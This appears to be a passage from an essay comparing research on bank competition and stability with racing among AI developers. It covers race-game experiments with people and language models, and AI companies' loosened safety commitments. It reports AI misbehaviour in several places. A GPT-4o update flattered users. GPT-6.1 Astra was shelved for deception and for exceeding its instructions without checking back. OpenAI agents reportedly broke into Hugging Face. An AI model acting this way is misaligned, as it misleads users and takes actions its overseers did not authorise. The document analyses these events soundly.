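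The number of banks can also affect how failures spread. Suppose a bank can't repay its debts today, but could repay them in full if its creditors waited a month. If it owes everything to one large bank, that bank may wait, because it would lose more by forcing a sale. If it owes a little to each of a thousand small banks, no single one can save it by waiting alone, so each may demand repayment at once. A few large banks could therefore make it easier to stop a crisis, although Allen and Gale note that even a small group may fail to cooperate.

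The number of banks can also be a poor measure of competition, because a market with more banks can be less competitive. In another of Allen and Gale's models, customers find it costly to search for a better offer. Many banks with one branch each may then all charge the monopoly price, while two banks with branches in every town compete for the same customers and may charge the competitive price.

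Competition between banks may be worthwhile even if it causes more failures. Banking crises are expensive but happen perhaps once a decade or once every few decades, while customers pay for weak competition every year. In Allen and Gale's benchmark model, some bank failures are efficient because simple deposit contracts can't adjust to every event. However, the model leaves out unemployment and the cost of bankruptcies, two of the main reasons people fear banking crises.

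### Banks that are too big to fail

In the gambling model, a bank that gambles and fails always loses its franchise, but governments often rescue large banks. In May 1984 American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, then one of the country's largest banks, and protected even its uninsured depositors and other creditors. That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, told Congress that regulators would not let the very largest banks fail. In response, investors bid up the shares of the banks they thought he meant, while the shares of other banks fell.

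Economists call such banks *too big to fail*. The prospect of a rescue can cancel out the caution that high profits encourage. In the gambling example, the bank facing weak competition stays prudent because gambling would bring an immediate gain of $4.80 but an expected loss of $5.40 in future profit. If the government would rescue the bank and leave its owners in place with probability q, the expected loss falls to 5.40 × (1 − q), and the bank gambles if q is above about 11 percent. A merger could therefore make a bank both more profitable and riskier if it made the bank large enough to expect a rescue.

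A government can preserve some of a bank's incentive to avoid failure by protecting depositors but not owners. Continental's shareholders, for example, lost nearly everything. But creditors who expect a rescue will lend to a risky bank at low interest rates, so they don't restrain it as they otherwise might.

Crises can also make large banks larger. After the 2008 financial crisis, IESE, the business school where Vives teaches, said Western governments were promoting bank mergers without regard for competition. The British government set aside competition concerns to let Lloyds TSB take over its failing rival HBOS. It then had to rescue the merged bank too, and ended up owning more than 40 percent of it.

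Splitting up large banks doesn't remove the problem if the smaller ones take the same risks. A government that could let any one of them fail may still have to step in when hundreds fail together. In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, hundreds of mostly small lenders failed. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses at $180 billion, or 3.2 percent of national output.

### Why capital requirements may not be enough

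Regulators' main tool against gambling is a *capital requirement*, which makes owners put a minimum amount of their own money into the bank so that they have more to lose if a gamble fails. But Hellmann and colleagues point out that capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces the bank's future profits and therefore its franchise value.

In the gambling example, suppose the bank's owners could earn 12 percent on their money elsewhere, compared with 8 percent from prudent loans. An extra dollar of capital then has two opposite effects:

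- It makes gambling less attractive by 5.4 cents, because the owners get back $1.08 if the bank invests the dollar prudently but only $1.026 on average if it gambles.
- It reduces the yearly profit from prudent loans by 4 cents, which reduces the future profit at stake by 36 cents. The expected loss from gambling therefore falls by 3.6 cents.

Together, these effects raise the payoff from prudence relative to gambling by only 1.8 cents. If the bank must hold $10 of capital for every $100 of deposits, the highest deposit rate at which it stays prudent rises from 2.6 to just under 2.8 percent. For a more patient bank, which values a dollar of next year's profit at 95 cents, the second effect is 7.6 cents, so the requirement makes gambling more attractive. But such a bank is less likely to gamble in the first place.

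The calculation assumes that the deposit rate stays the same. If all banks face the same requirement, they may instead pass its cost on to depositors by paying less interest. That would protect the banks' franchise value and make the requirement more effective, but the bank facing strong competition would still need about $59 of capital per $100 of deposits before it chose prudent loans. The figure depends on the invented numbers, but it illustrates how much capital it can take to replace lost franchise value.

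A bank that plans to gamble also has more reason to grow than a prudent one. At a deposit rate of 2.6 percent, an extra $100 of deposits earns the bank $5.40 if it lends prudently and an average of $10.26 if it gambles. A gambling bank can therefore afford to offer slightly more interest than its rivals and gamble with the deposits it takes from them. To prevent this, regulators have to require more capital than they would need to keep banks prudent if each bank's deposits were fixed.

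In the basic model of Hellmann and colleagues, combining a capital requirement with a limit on deposit rates always works better than a capital requirement alone. The limit can be above the rate prudent banks pay, so that it affects only banks trying to attract money for a gamble.

The United States limited deposit rates for decades, and the limits caused problems of their own. Banks that couldn't compete by raising rates gave away toasters and opened branches. After the 1973 oil shock, inflation rose above the limit, so savings lost value in the bank and depositors had a reason to move them elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues suggest tying the limit to the interest rate on government debt, which adjusts to expected inflation. They also mention restricting how fast a bank can grow, although that would hold back even banks that are growing because they are better run.

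## What do the data on banks show, and how far do they apply to AI?

Dozens of researchers have tested the competing theories on banks, and on average their results show that competition has almost no effect on stability. Individual studies find effects, but the direction depends on how they measure competition and how the country regulates its banks. The study that best isolates cause uses an entry rule from nineteenth-century America. It finds that easier entry led to more lending and more bank failures.

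### Concentrated markets can still be competitive

In a study of 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) found that banking crises were less likely where the three largest banks held more of the industry's assets. Crises were also less likely where banks were freer to compete because the law put fewer limits on opening a bank or on what banks could do.

These results would contradict each other if concentration were the opposite of competition. But three large banks can compete hard, especially if a new rival could open whenever they raised their prices. Researchers therefore use several measures of competition. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, describe the main ones:

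| Measure | What it captures | Sign of more competition |
|---|---|---|
| HHI, or the share of the three largest banks | How much of the market the biggest banks hold | A lower figure |
| Lerner index | The gap between price and marginal cost, as a share of the price | A lower figure |
| H-statistic | How much a bank's revenue rises when its own costs rise | A higher figure |
| Boone indicator | How much profit a bank loses by being less efficient than its rivals | A larger loss |

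Most published figures on AI suppliers give the number of suppliers or their market shares. Research on banks has found that these are poor measures of how hard companies compete.

### Two answers from Spain

*How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013) used data on Spanish banks to test Martinez-Miera and Repullo's idea that extra competition first makes banks safer and then riskier. The data supported this idea when the study measured competition by market concentration. When it used the Lerner index, the results fitted the franchise value theory better, because more market power was associated with less risk, but only in the loan market.

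Martín-Oliver, Ruano and Salas-Fumás (2020), in *How does bank competition affect credit risk?*, also studied Spain but reached a different conclusion. They analysed 3.7 million observations from 1992 to 2007 in the country's official credit register, which covers business loans above €6,000. They measured competition by the number of bank branches in a province, since small businesses usually borrow nearby. Loans defaulted less often in provinces with more branches. Their estimates imply that 10 percent more branches would lower the default rate by about 0.2 percentage points, from an average of about 3 percent. Concentration had no clear effect on defaults.

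The two studies conflict less than they seem to because, as in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, safer borrowers don't guarantee a safer bank. The second study's data also stop in 2007, just before a property crash that led Spain to request up to €100 billion of European aid for its banks. Loans made during the boom could have been riskier than their low default rates suggested.

### Why the effect differs between countries

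Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2011), in *Bank competition and stability*, asked why competition seems harmful in some countries and harmless in others. They measured each bank's market power with the Lerner index and its stability with the *Z-score*:

Z = (R + E) ÷ σ

Here R is the bank's yearly profit and E is its owners' capital, both as a percentage of its assets. σ is the standard deviation of R. A bank with a profit of 1 percent, capital of 9 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has a Z-score of 5, which means its profit would have to fall five standard deviations below average to wipe out its capital.

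The study covered 79 countries from 1994 to 2009. On average, banks with more market power were more stable. *Bank competition and stability*, the researchers' summary on VoxEU, reports that a one-standard-deviation fall in market power went with a 20 percent fall in the Z-score, which would take the example bank from 5 to 4. But the relationship varied greatly, and in some countries banks with more market power were less stable.

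Several features of a country made competition look more harmful:

- Generous deposit insurance gives banks with thin profits more reason to gamble.
- Limits on the businesses a bank can enter make banks more alike, so they are more likely to take the same risks.
- Good systems for sharing information about borrowers already discourage borrowers from defaulting, so the lower loan rates that come with competition add less safety.

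Beck and colleagues then estimated that the same loss of market power would go with a 38 percent fall in the Z-score, almost twice as much, in a country that had made deposit insurance more generous and restricted banks' activities. Some governments made or considered such changes after the 2008 crisis. Stricter capital requirements did not weaken the link between competition and fragility.

Beck and colleagues compared banks in the same country and year, so a national recession can't explain the results. But profit raises both the Lerner index and the Z-score, so part of the link between them may come from how they are calculated. The researchers avoid claiming that market power causes stability.

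### What 1,360 estimates add up to

Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and converted them to a common scale, the partial correlation. This runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely competition and stability move together after allowing for other factors:

partial correlation = t ÷ √(t² + df)

In this formula, t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. With 1,000 observations, an estimate that just passes the usual test of statistical significance (t = 2) has a partial correlation of 0.06. Economists commonly treat partial correlations below 0.07 as negligible.

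The average was −0.001. This would be misleading if researchers had tended to leave results of one kind unpublished, so Havránek and Žigraiová checked whether the imprecise estimates were scattered evenly around the precise ones, as they should be if no results are missing. The imprecise estimates were skewed towards showing that competition is harmful, which suggests that some results in its favour were missing. Correcting for this raised the average to between 0.005 and 0.086, depending on the method, and 10 of the 12 corrected figures were still below 0.07.

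In *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019) repeated the analysis and added 762 estimates from 35 other studies. The average of all 1,360 estimates was again −0.001, and the new studies alone also showed a negligible effect. The evidence for selective publication was weaker.

The original analysis also reported 13 findings about how a study's data and methods affect its results, but only two clearly held up. One was that studies using the H-statistic tend to find competition more favourable to stability. When Bandaranayake and colleagues re-entered the data from the original 31 studies, they matched about 95 percent of the entries but confirmed only six of the 13 findings. So the choice of measure matters, but nobody has a reliable list of the conditions under which competition helps stability.

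Competition could also have effects that average out to zero. For example, it might make banks safer in half of all countries and equally riskier in the other half. Or the first few rivals might make banks safer and later ones make them riskier, which could also average out to zero because most studies fit a single straight line to the data.

Newer studies still disagree. *Competition and Financial Stability in the European Listed Banks*, by López-Penabad, Iglesias-Casal and Silva Neto, found that among 117 banks from 2011 to 2018, those with more market power took less risk, with no sign of a U-shaped relationship. *Banks' Risk-Taking, Stability, and Competition* (Abu Abbas, 2024) also linked competition to more risk, among 42 banks listed in the Gulf states. But *The Effect of Bank Competitiveness on Banking Stability in Indonesia* linked competition to more stability among 88 banks from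 2010 to 2024.

### A natural experiment in small American towns

Most of these studies struggle to separate cause from effect. A booming town attracts new banks and also makes loans look safe, so a researcher could wrongly credit the safe loans to competition. According to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the ideal experiment would randomly vary the barriers to opening a bank across otherwise identical towns. Nobody can run that experiment, but an old American law created similar conditions.

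Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compare existing banks in similar towns, some better protected from new rivals than others. The difference in protection came from the capital legally required to open a national bank, which was $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people and twice that in a larger town. When a census showed that a town had passed 6,000, opening a new bank there became harder, but the banks already in the town could keep their old level of capital.

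Banks in towns with lower entry barriers lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. Those towns also had more economic activity. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis with different sets of towns and extra control variables. The results mostly held, though both changes affected them somewhat.

This is the strongest evidence that competition can make banks riskier, but it comes from small towns in a country with no central bank. Competition also benefited the towns, so they may have been better off overall even though it led more banks to fail.

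More recent American reforms, which opened states' markets to banks from other states in the 1990s, let researchers look at borrowers too. In research described in the Fox School of Business's *To Bank or Not to Bank*, Sudipta Basu found that businesses took less risk on average after outside banks entered, as Boyd and de Nicoló's theory predicts. But Cathcart and Dufour, in *Corporate bankruptcy and banking deregulation*, found no average effect of deregulation on bankruptcies and a significant increase among heavily indebted companies, possibly because those companies had to pay more to borrow.

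Competition can also strengthen an industry by closing its weakest companies. In the 1920s and 1930s, American states that let banks open branches had lower bank failure rates, although banks with branches were more likely to fail. Carlson and Mitchener's *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* explains this by showing that branch banking increased competition and forced weak banks out.

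### The bank data measure a different kind of safety

None of these studies includes an AI company, so they provide no direct evidence about how careful AI suppliers are. They identify mechanisms that operate in banking, some of which may also operate in AI.

The largest difference is that most of the bank studies measure "stability" by how likely a bank is to lose its capital, while an AI supplier can be very profitable and still sell a dangerous model. A bank loses money on its bad loans, but a supplier may lose nothing when its model helps a criminal. Competition could therefore change suppliers' safety margins even if it leaves banks' finances unchanged.

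The Spanish loan data are a closer match because they measure how often the product itself fails. But AI has no equivalent of the credit register. Researchers comparing suppliers' failures mostly rely on news reports and company disclosures, which miss many failures that deployers notice and fix on their own.

### Do AI suppliers have a franchise to protect?

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, was an AI business that lost its franchise much as a bank would. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits that month and accused it of withholding video of the accident. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a little over a year later. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business, which investors had once valued at about $30 billion.

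Cruise needed a permit, as a bank needs a charter, but a supplier of language models generally needs no licence. It therefore risks losing future profits only if customers leave or courts award large damages. Even so, the risk of losing a small share of its future business could make it more careful. In the earlier example, a supplier gained $5 million by cutting safety tests, which raised the chance of harm by one percentage point and added $1 million in expected liability. If the harm would also cost it $400 million in future profit, its expected loss rises to $5 million, which cancels the gain. For a company worth $100 billion, $400 million is 0.4 percent of its value. But this prospect deters the supplier only if people can trace the harm to it.

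The value of AI companies also depends heavily on profits they have not yet earned. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion while it was losing billions of dollars a year. Unlike a bank with a secure local market, an AI supplier could lose those future profits if it fell behind its competitors, as well as if it had a serious accident. If investors expect most of the profit to go to the leading company, a high valuation can give a supplier a reason to hurry.

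A supplier that has fallen behind has less to lose. Beck and colleagues found that distressed banks were more likely to take aggressive risks in competitive markets. A struggling AI developer could plausibly take similar risks with its safety tests, but the banking result doesn't prove that it would.

### Who plays the part of the insured depositor?

No group in AI quite matches insured depositors, who fund a bank but have little reason to check its risks. Investors fund AI companies, but nobody has promised to repay them if the company fails. Deployers often rely on a supplier's assurances without checking them, as the British survey found, but they can suffer when a product fails. Outsiders bear some of the losses, but they don't fund the company and haven't agreed to take the risk.

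Banks and AI suppliers can both leave others to bear part of the losses they cause. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so if a supplier worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, others bear at least 90 percent of the cost even if the courts hold the supplier fully liable. Keeley's argument requires only that those who gain from a risk don't bear all of its losses.

Easier entry made banks in the nineteenth-century United States take more risk, even though there was no federal deposit insurance and shareholders of a failed national bank could owe up to the face value of their shares on top of what they had invested. So the absence of insured depositors in AI is not a good reason to dismiss the comparison with banks.

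### Could there be a run on an AI supplier?

A bank is vulnerable to a run because it promises to repay depositors at any time but lends their money for years. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

Unlike bank depositors, an AI supplier's customers have no reason to leave just because others are leaving. If half of them leave, the other half still get their answers, perhaps faster because the servers are less busy. The supplier loses revenue but doesn't have to repay money it has already spent.

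Employees can behave more like depositors. Someone who expects most colleagues to leave has a strong reason to leave too, because the company may not survive without them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft. The board brought Altman back within five days of dismissing him.

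Lenders and investors could also all withdraw at once. AI developers sign long contracts for computing power and count on raising part of the money later. If investors lose confidence, a developer could run out of cash even if its models work well. Its cloud supplier would then lose a large customer and possibly an investment, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all put money into developers that rent their computers. Losses spread in a similar way between banks that lend to each other, but no study has measured how far they would spread in AI.

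### Would a government rescue an AI supplier?

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to pay for chips, then quickly withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed.

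That answer is reasonable if one developer fails and deployers can switch in time, but it is weaker if the developers fail together. Economists call the pressure to rescue banks that fail together *too many to fail*. Beck and colleagues describe how this pressure gives banks a reason to take the same risks as their rivals, because a bank that fails alone gets no help. AI developers have made similar bets on large models and data centres, so one fall in demand could hurt all five. They have good commercial reasons for these bets, so the similarity isn't evidence that they expect a rescue.

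### Capital rules and closing a failed company

Banks must hold capital in proportion to the risks they take. AI suppliers face no comparable requirement to set money aside for the harm their models might do. Leading developers' published safety policies can commit them to tests and safeguards, but create no fund to pay victims.

The evidence from banks doesn't establish how well a capital rule for AI would work. Martín-Oliver and colleagues found that Spanish banks with more capital made safer loans, while Beck and colleagues found that strict capital requirements did little to offset competition. Bank regulators can use data on millions of past loans to estimate losses, but nobody has similar data on AI catastrophes, so an AI regulator would largely have to guess how much capital to require for a new model.

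Regulators also have a procedure for closing a bank. American authorities often take over a failing bank on a Friday and reopen it under a new owner on Monday, with insured deposits intact. Large banks must also plan how to wind themselves up. The OECD points out a tension between competition, which relies on companies being able to leave the market, and bank regulation, which tries to prevent disorderly exits. A good closure procedure eases this tension because it lets weak companies fail without serious harm to their customers.

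AI suppliers have such a procedure only for planned changes. Anthropic, for example, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. A bankrupt supplier might not be able to keep that promise. American bankruptcy law can let a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts, but somebody would have to keep paying for the expensive chips that a large model runs on.

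The law also treats a bankrupt company's assets mainly as a source of money for its creditors. The genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, and a court approved the sale of its assets, including the genetic data of millions of customers, for $305 million. American bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman to examine the sale of personal data, but not for anyone to check whether the buyer of an AI model would keep the model's safeguards in place.

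## How have people and AI companies behaved under competitive pressure?

Evidence from banks can only suggest how AI suppliers might behave. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people or AI models play a race game, and from what AI companies have done since their race began in earnest in 2022. Some of this evidence fits the idea that rivalry reduces safety, but none of it measures how much of the decline is due to competition.

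### A race game with real money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, as two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

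Choosing Unsafe put a player's earnings at risk only if that player won. The winner's chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The table shows each player's expected earnings in a nine-round game, then how often people chose Unsafe after the first round. The last column gives the prediction that *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports from a model in which players copy strategies that earn more.

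| Maximum risk | Points each if both always choose Safe | Points each if both always choose Unsafe | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% | 99% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% | 2% |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, two players who choose Unsafe do slightly better than two careful players, so the game is hardly a race to the bottom. At 60 and 90 percent, players lose heavily when both choose Unsafe, but people still chose it more than half the time.

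One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice can win the game. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and both players have chosen Safe in every round but one. A player who chooses Unsafe in that round wins by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. That raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99 and leaves the rival with fewer than 9.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and those who picked riskier gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the first two.

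They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, which makes these findings more tentative. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Their odds of switching were about 1.8 times as high (a coefficient of 0.61 in a logistic regression on 2,888 decisions by 338 people). For example, a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe choice would have a 65 percent chance after an Unsafe one.

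Some of this may not be copying. When Fernández Domingos and Han accounted for some pairs being more prone to Unsafe choices throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. But copying also gives the players in a pair similar habits, so this adjustment could hide some real copying.

The evidence that players took more risk when they were behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (a coefficient of −0.30). This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with leaders slightly more likely to choose it again.

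The rules also meant that only a winner could suffer the setback, so players who were behind and expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. A real company that is behind, though, can still release a dangerous model and have to pay for the harm.

A more basic limitation is that every player in the experiment had exactly one rival. The results show how people respond to a rival's choices, but not whether they would have been more careful with no rival or less careful with several. Unsafe choices also put nobody else in danger, and players could earn only a few pounds.

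### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 22 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent.

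Players with similar averages could behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 percent of the time, almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move barely predicted its next one. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is roughly the best strategy given the payoffs in the table.

The instructions mattered much more than any of this. Pham and colleagues had each model play an executive and varied how willing to take risks they said the executive was. The share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the least cautious description than with the most cautious. If a company let such a model make decisions about its products, the company's instructions could matter more than the model's default behavior.

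In the study's races with more than two players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased. The payoffs for each round also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of competition.

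It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, since a model can make a sensible-looking choice even if it can't correctly work out whether it is ahead. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those that required working out the current state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs.

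### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of competitive pressure on real companies. Google had announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the general public, partly because it could give false or offensive answers. In January 2023, the New York Times reported on an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public two months later.

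Anthropic also held back a model, an early version of Claude that it finished training in the summer of 2022 but did not release until March 2023. According to a later report in TIME, the company wanted to do more safety testing and was wary of starting a race. OpenAI then started one by releasing ChatGPT, which became the best-known chatbot in the world.

This is better evidence than most, because Google did not choose when ChatGPT would appear. When Google held back earlier, it had a secure business and could wait, as AT&T could when it kept the answering machine off the market. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would tolerate its mistakes. Learning that might have led Google to release its own sooner, even if it had not feared losing customers.

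### Shorter tests and a flattering update

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to test some of its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones. The Decoder also noted reports that OpenAI's safety reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4.

OpenAI attributed the change to efficiency. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, describes automated tests that can "keep up with this faster cadence" of releases, alongside slower reviews by experts. It adds that OpenAI can now improve models without always doing a major new training run. A small update may need less testing than a new model, and a computer can run in an hour what once took a team a week, so a shorter testing period is not necessarily less careful. But people with time to explore may find problems that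 automated tests miss, because those tests look for problems somebody has already thought of.

OpenAI missed such a problem that same month. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said its standard tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later described as "the wrong call".

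OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did not attribute the mistake to pressure from rivals, and a monopolist could have made the same one. But the episode suggests that pleasing customers can diverge from serving them well in deployed products, as it did in the laboratory when El and Zou trained models to win over simulated readers. The quick withdrawal supports the more hopeful view of customers' influence, since the fault was public and users could easily switch to a rival.

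### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten days before the flattering update, OpenAI published a clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. Its reason is that such a release would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". For example, if criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a rival's model, blocking the same requests in ChatGPT protects fewer people.

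To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the risk, judge that its own change would not meaningfully add to it, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

That last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but still lets it lower its standard in response to the company that is. If every developer adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lower the minimum for all of them, much as the most reckless developer does in Polborn's model. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and noted that OpenAI had stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation. OpenAI said it dropped that requirement because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe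 harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing a commitment that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The policy had required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer, if its safety measures could not keep up.

The commitment had been getting weaker for some time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI adopted a similar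 exception six months later.

Anthropic has given several reasons for dropping the pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

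In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also described problems that had less to do with rivals: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the protections it might eventually need. According to a RAND report it cited, the highest level of security against theft by foreign governments was "currently not possible".

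The competitive argument is a forecast about a situation that Anthropic says "has not yet arisen". The company expected that a pause would lose it customers, and it changed the policy before any pause had done so.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither condition covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most.

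The change did not remove any protection that Anthropic was already using. Williams and Freund were mostly critical at first but became more favourable, because they doubted that the company would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The new policy requires regular public reports on risk, though Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

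Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely are less forgiving and think it broke its commitments, thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that its organisers also cited the dropped pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatures show how much trust the company had lost but are not new evidence about how it tests its models.

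A company can also loosen a rule without mentioning competition, as Anthropic did in an earlier change. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed a security standard so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee able to steal a model. Anthropic said that so few employees could steal a model that they did not significantly affect the risk. Eight days after the change, it released the first model to which it applied the standard. Its reason may be correct, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic understood the threat better or wanted to meet the standard in time for the release.

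### A model held back and rules that spread

The best evidence against erosion is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it had shelved the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

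OpenAI gave up a valuable product when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. But holding the model back hurt OpenAI less than it would have a year earlier, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models the week before the news. Besides the test results, OpenAI had reason to be cautious because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident could have been very expensive.

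Customers' preferences may also have contributed to the decision to shelve the model. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts will quickly notice if the agent lies or exceeds its instructions, and will suffer much of the harm. Competition should make a supplier more careful under these conditions, so the decision could be a result of competition.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. The release implies that OpenAI thought the model was good enough, and the company said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same alignment tests to tell whether the new model was more honest or the standard for release was lower. Other results from November measure different things. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for general ability,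 and Sarah Wang found that it did worse than chance at picking the better of two proposals for safety research.

Companies have also copied each other's precautions. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so. Anthropic has an interest in exaggerating its influence, but OpenAI confirms some of it in footnotes to its 2025 framework, noting that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI also notes that a framework from Meta helped it decide which risks to track. Companies also commonly publish a *system card*, a report on a model's tests and known risks, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023.

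Government pressure, as well as rivalry, encouraged AI companies to publish safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish them, and California, New York and the EU have since started to require them. But companies in a hurry sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published the model's safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

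Companies most readily copy safety practices that take little time or money. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, though this won't necessarily include delaying a release. A report or a filter takes some staff time, while a three-month delay can lose a company customers. Companies can also follow each other in weakening their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to do this without adding reports like Anthropic's.

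### Why this record cannot settle the cause

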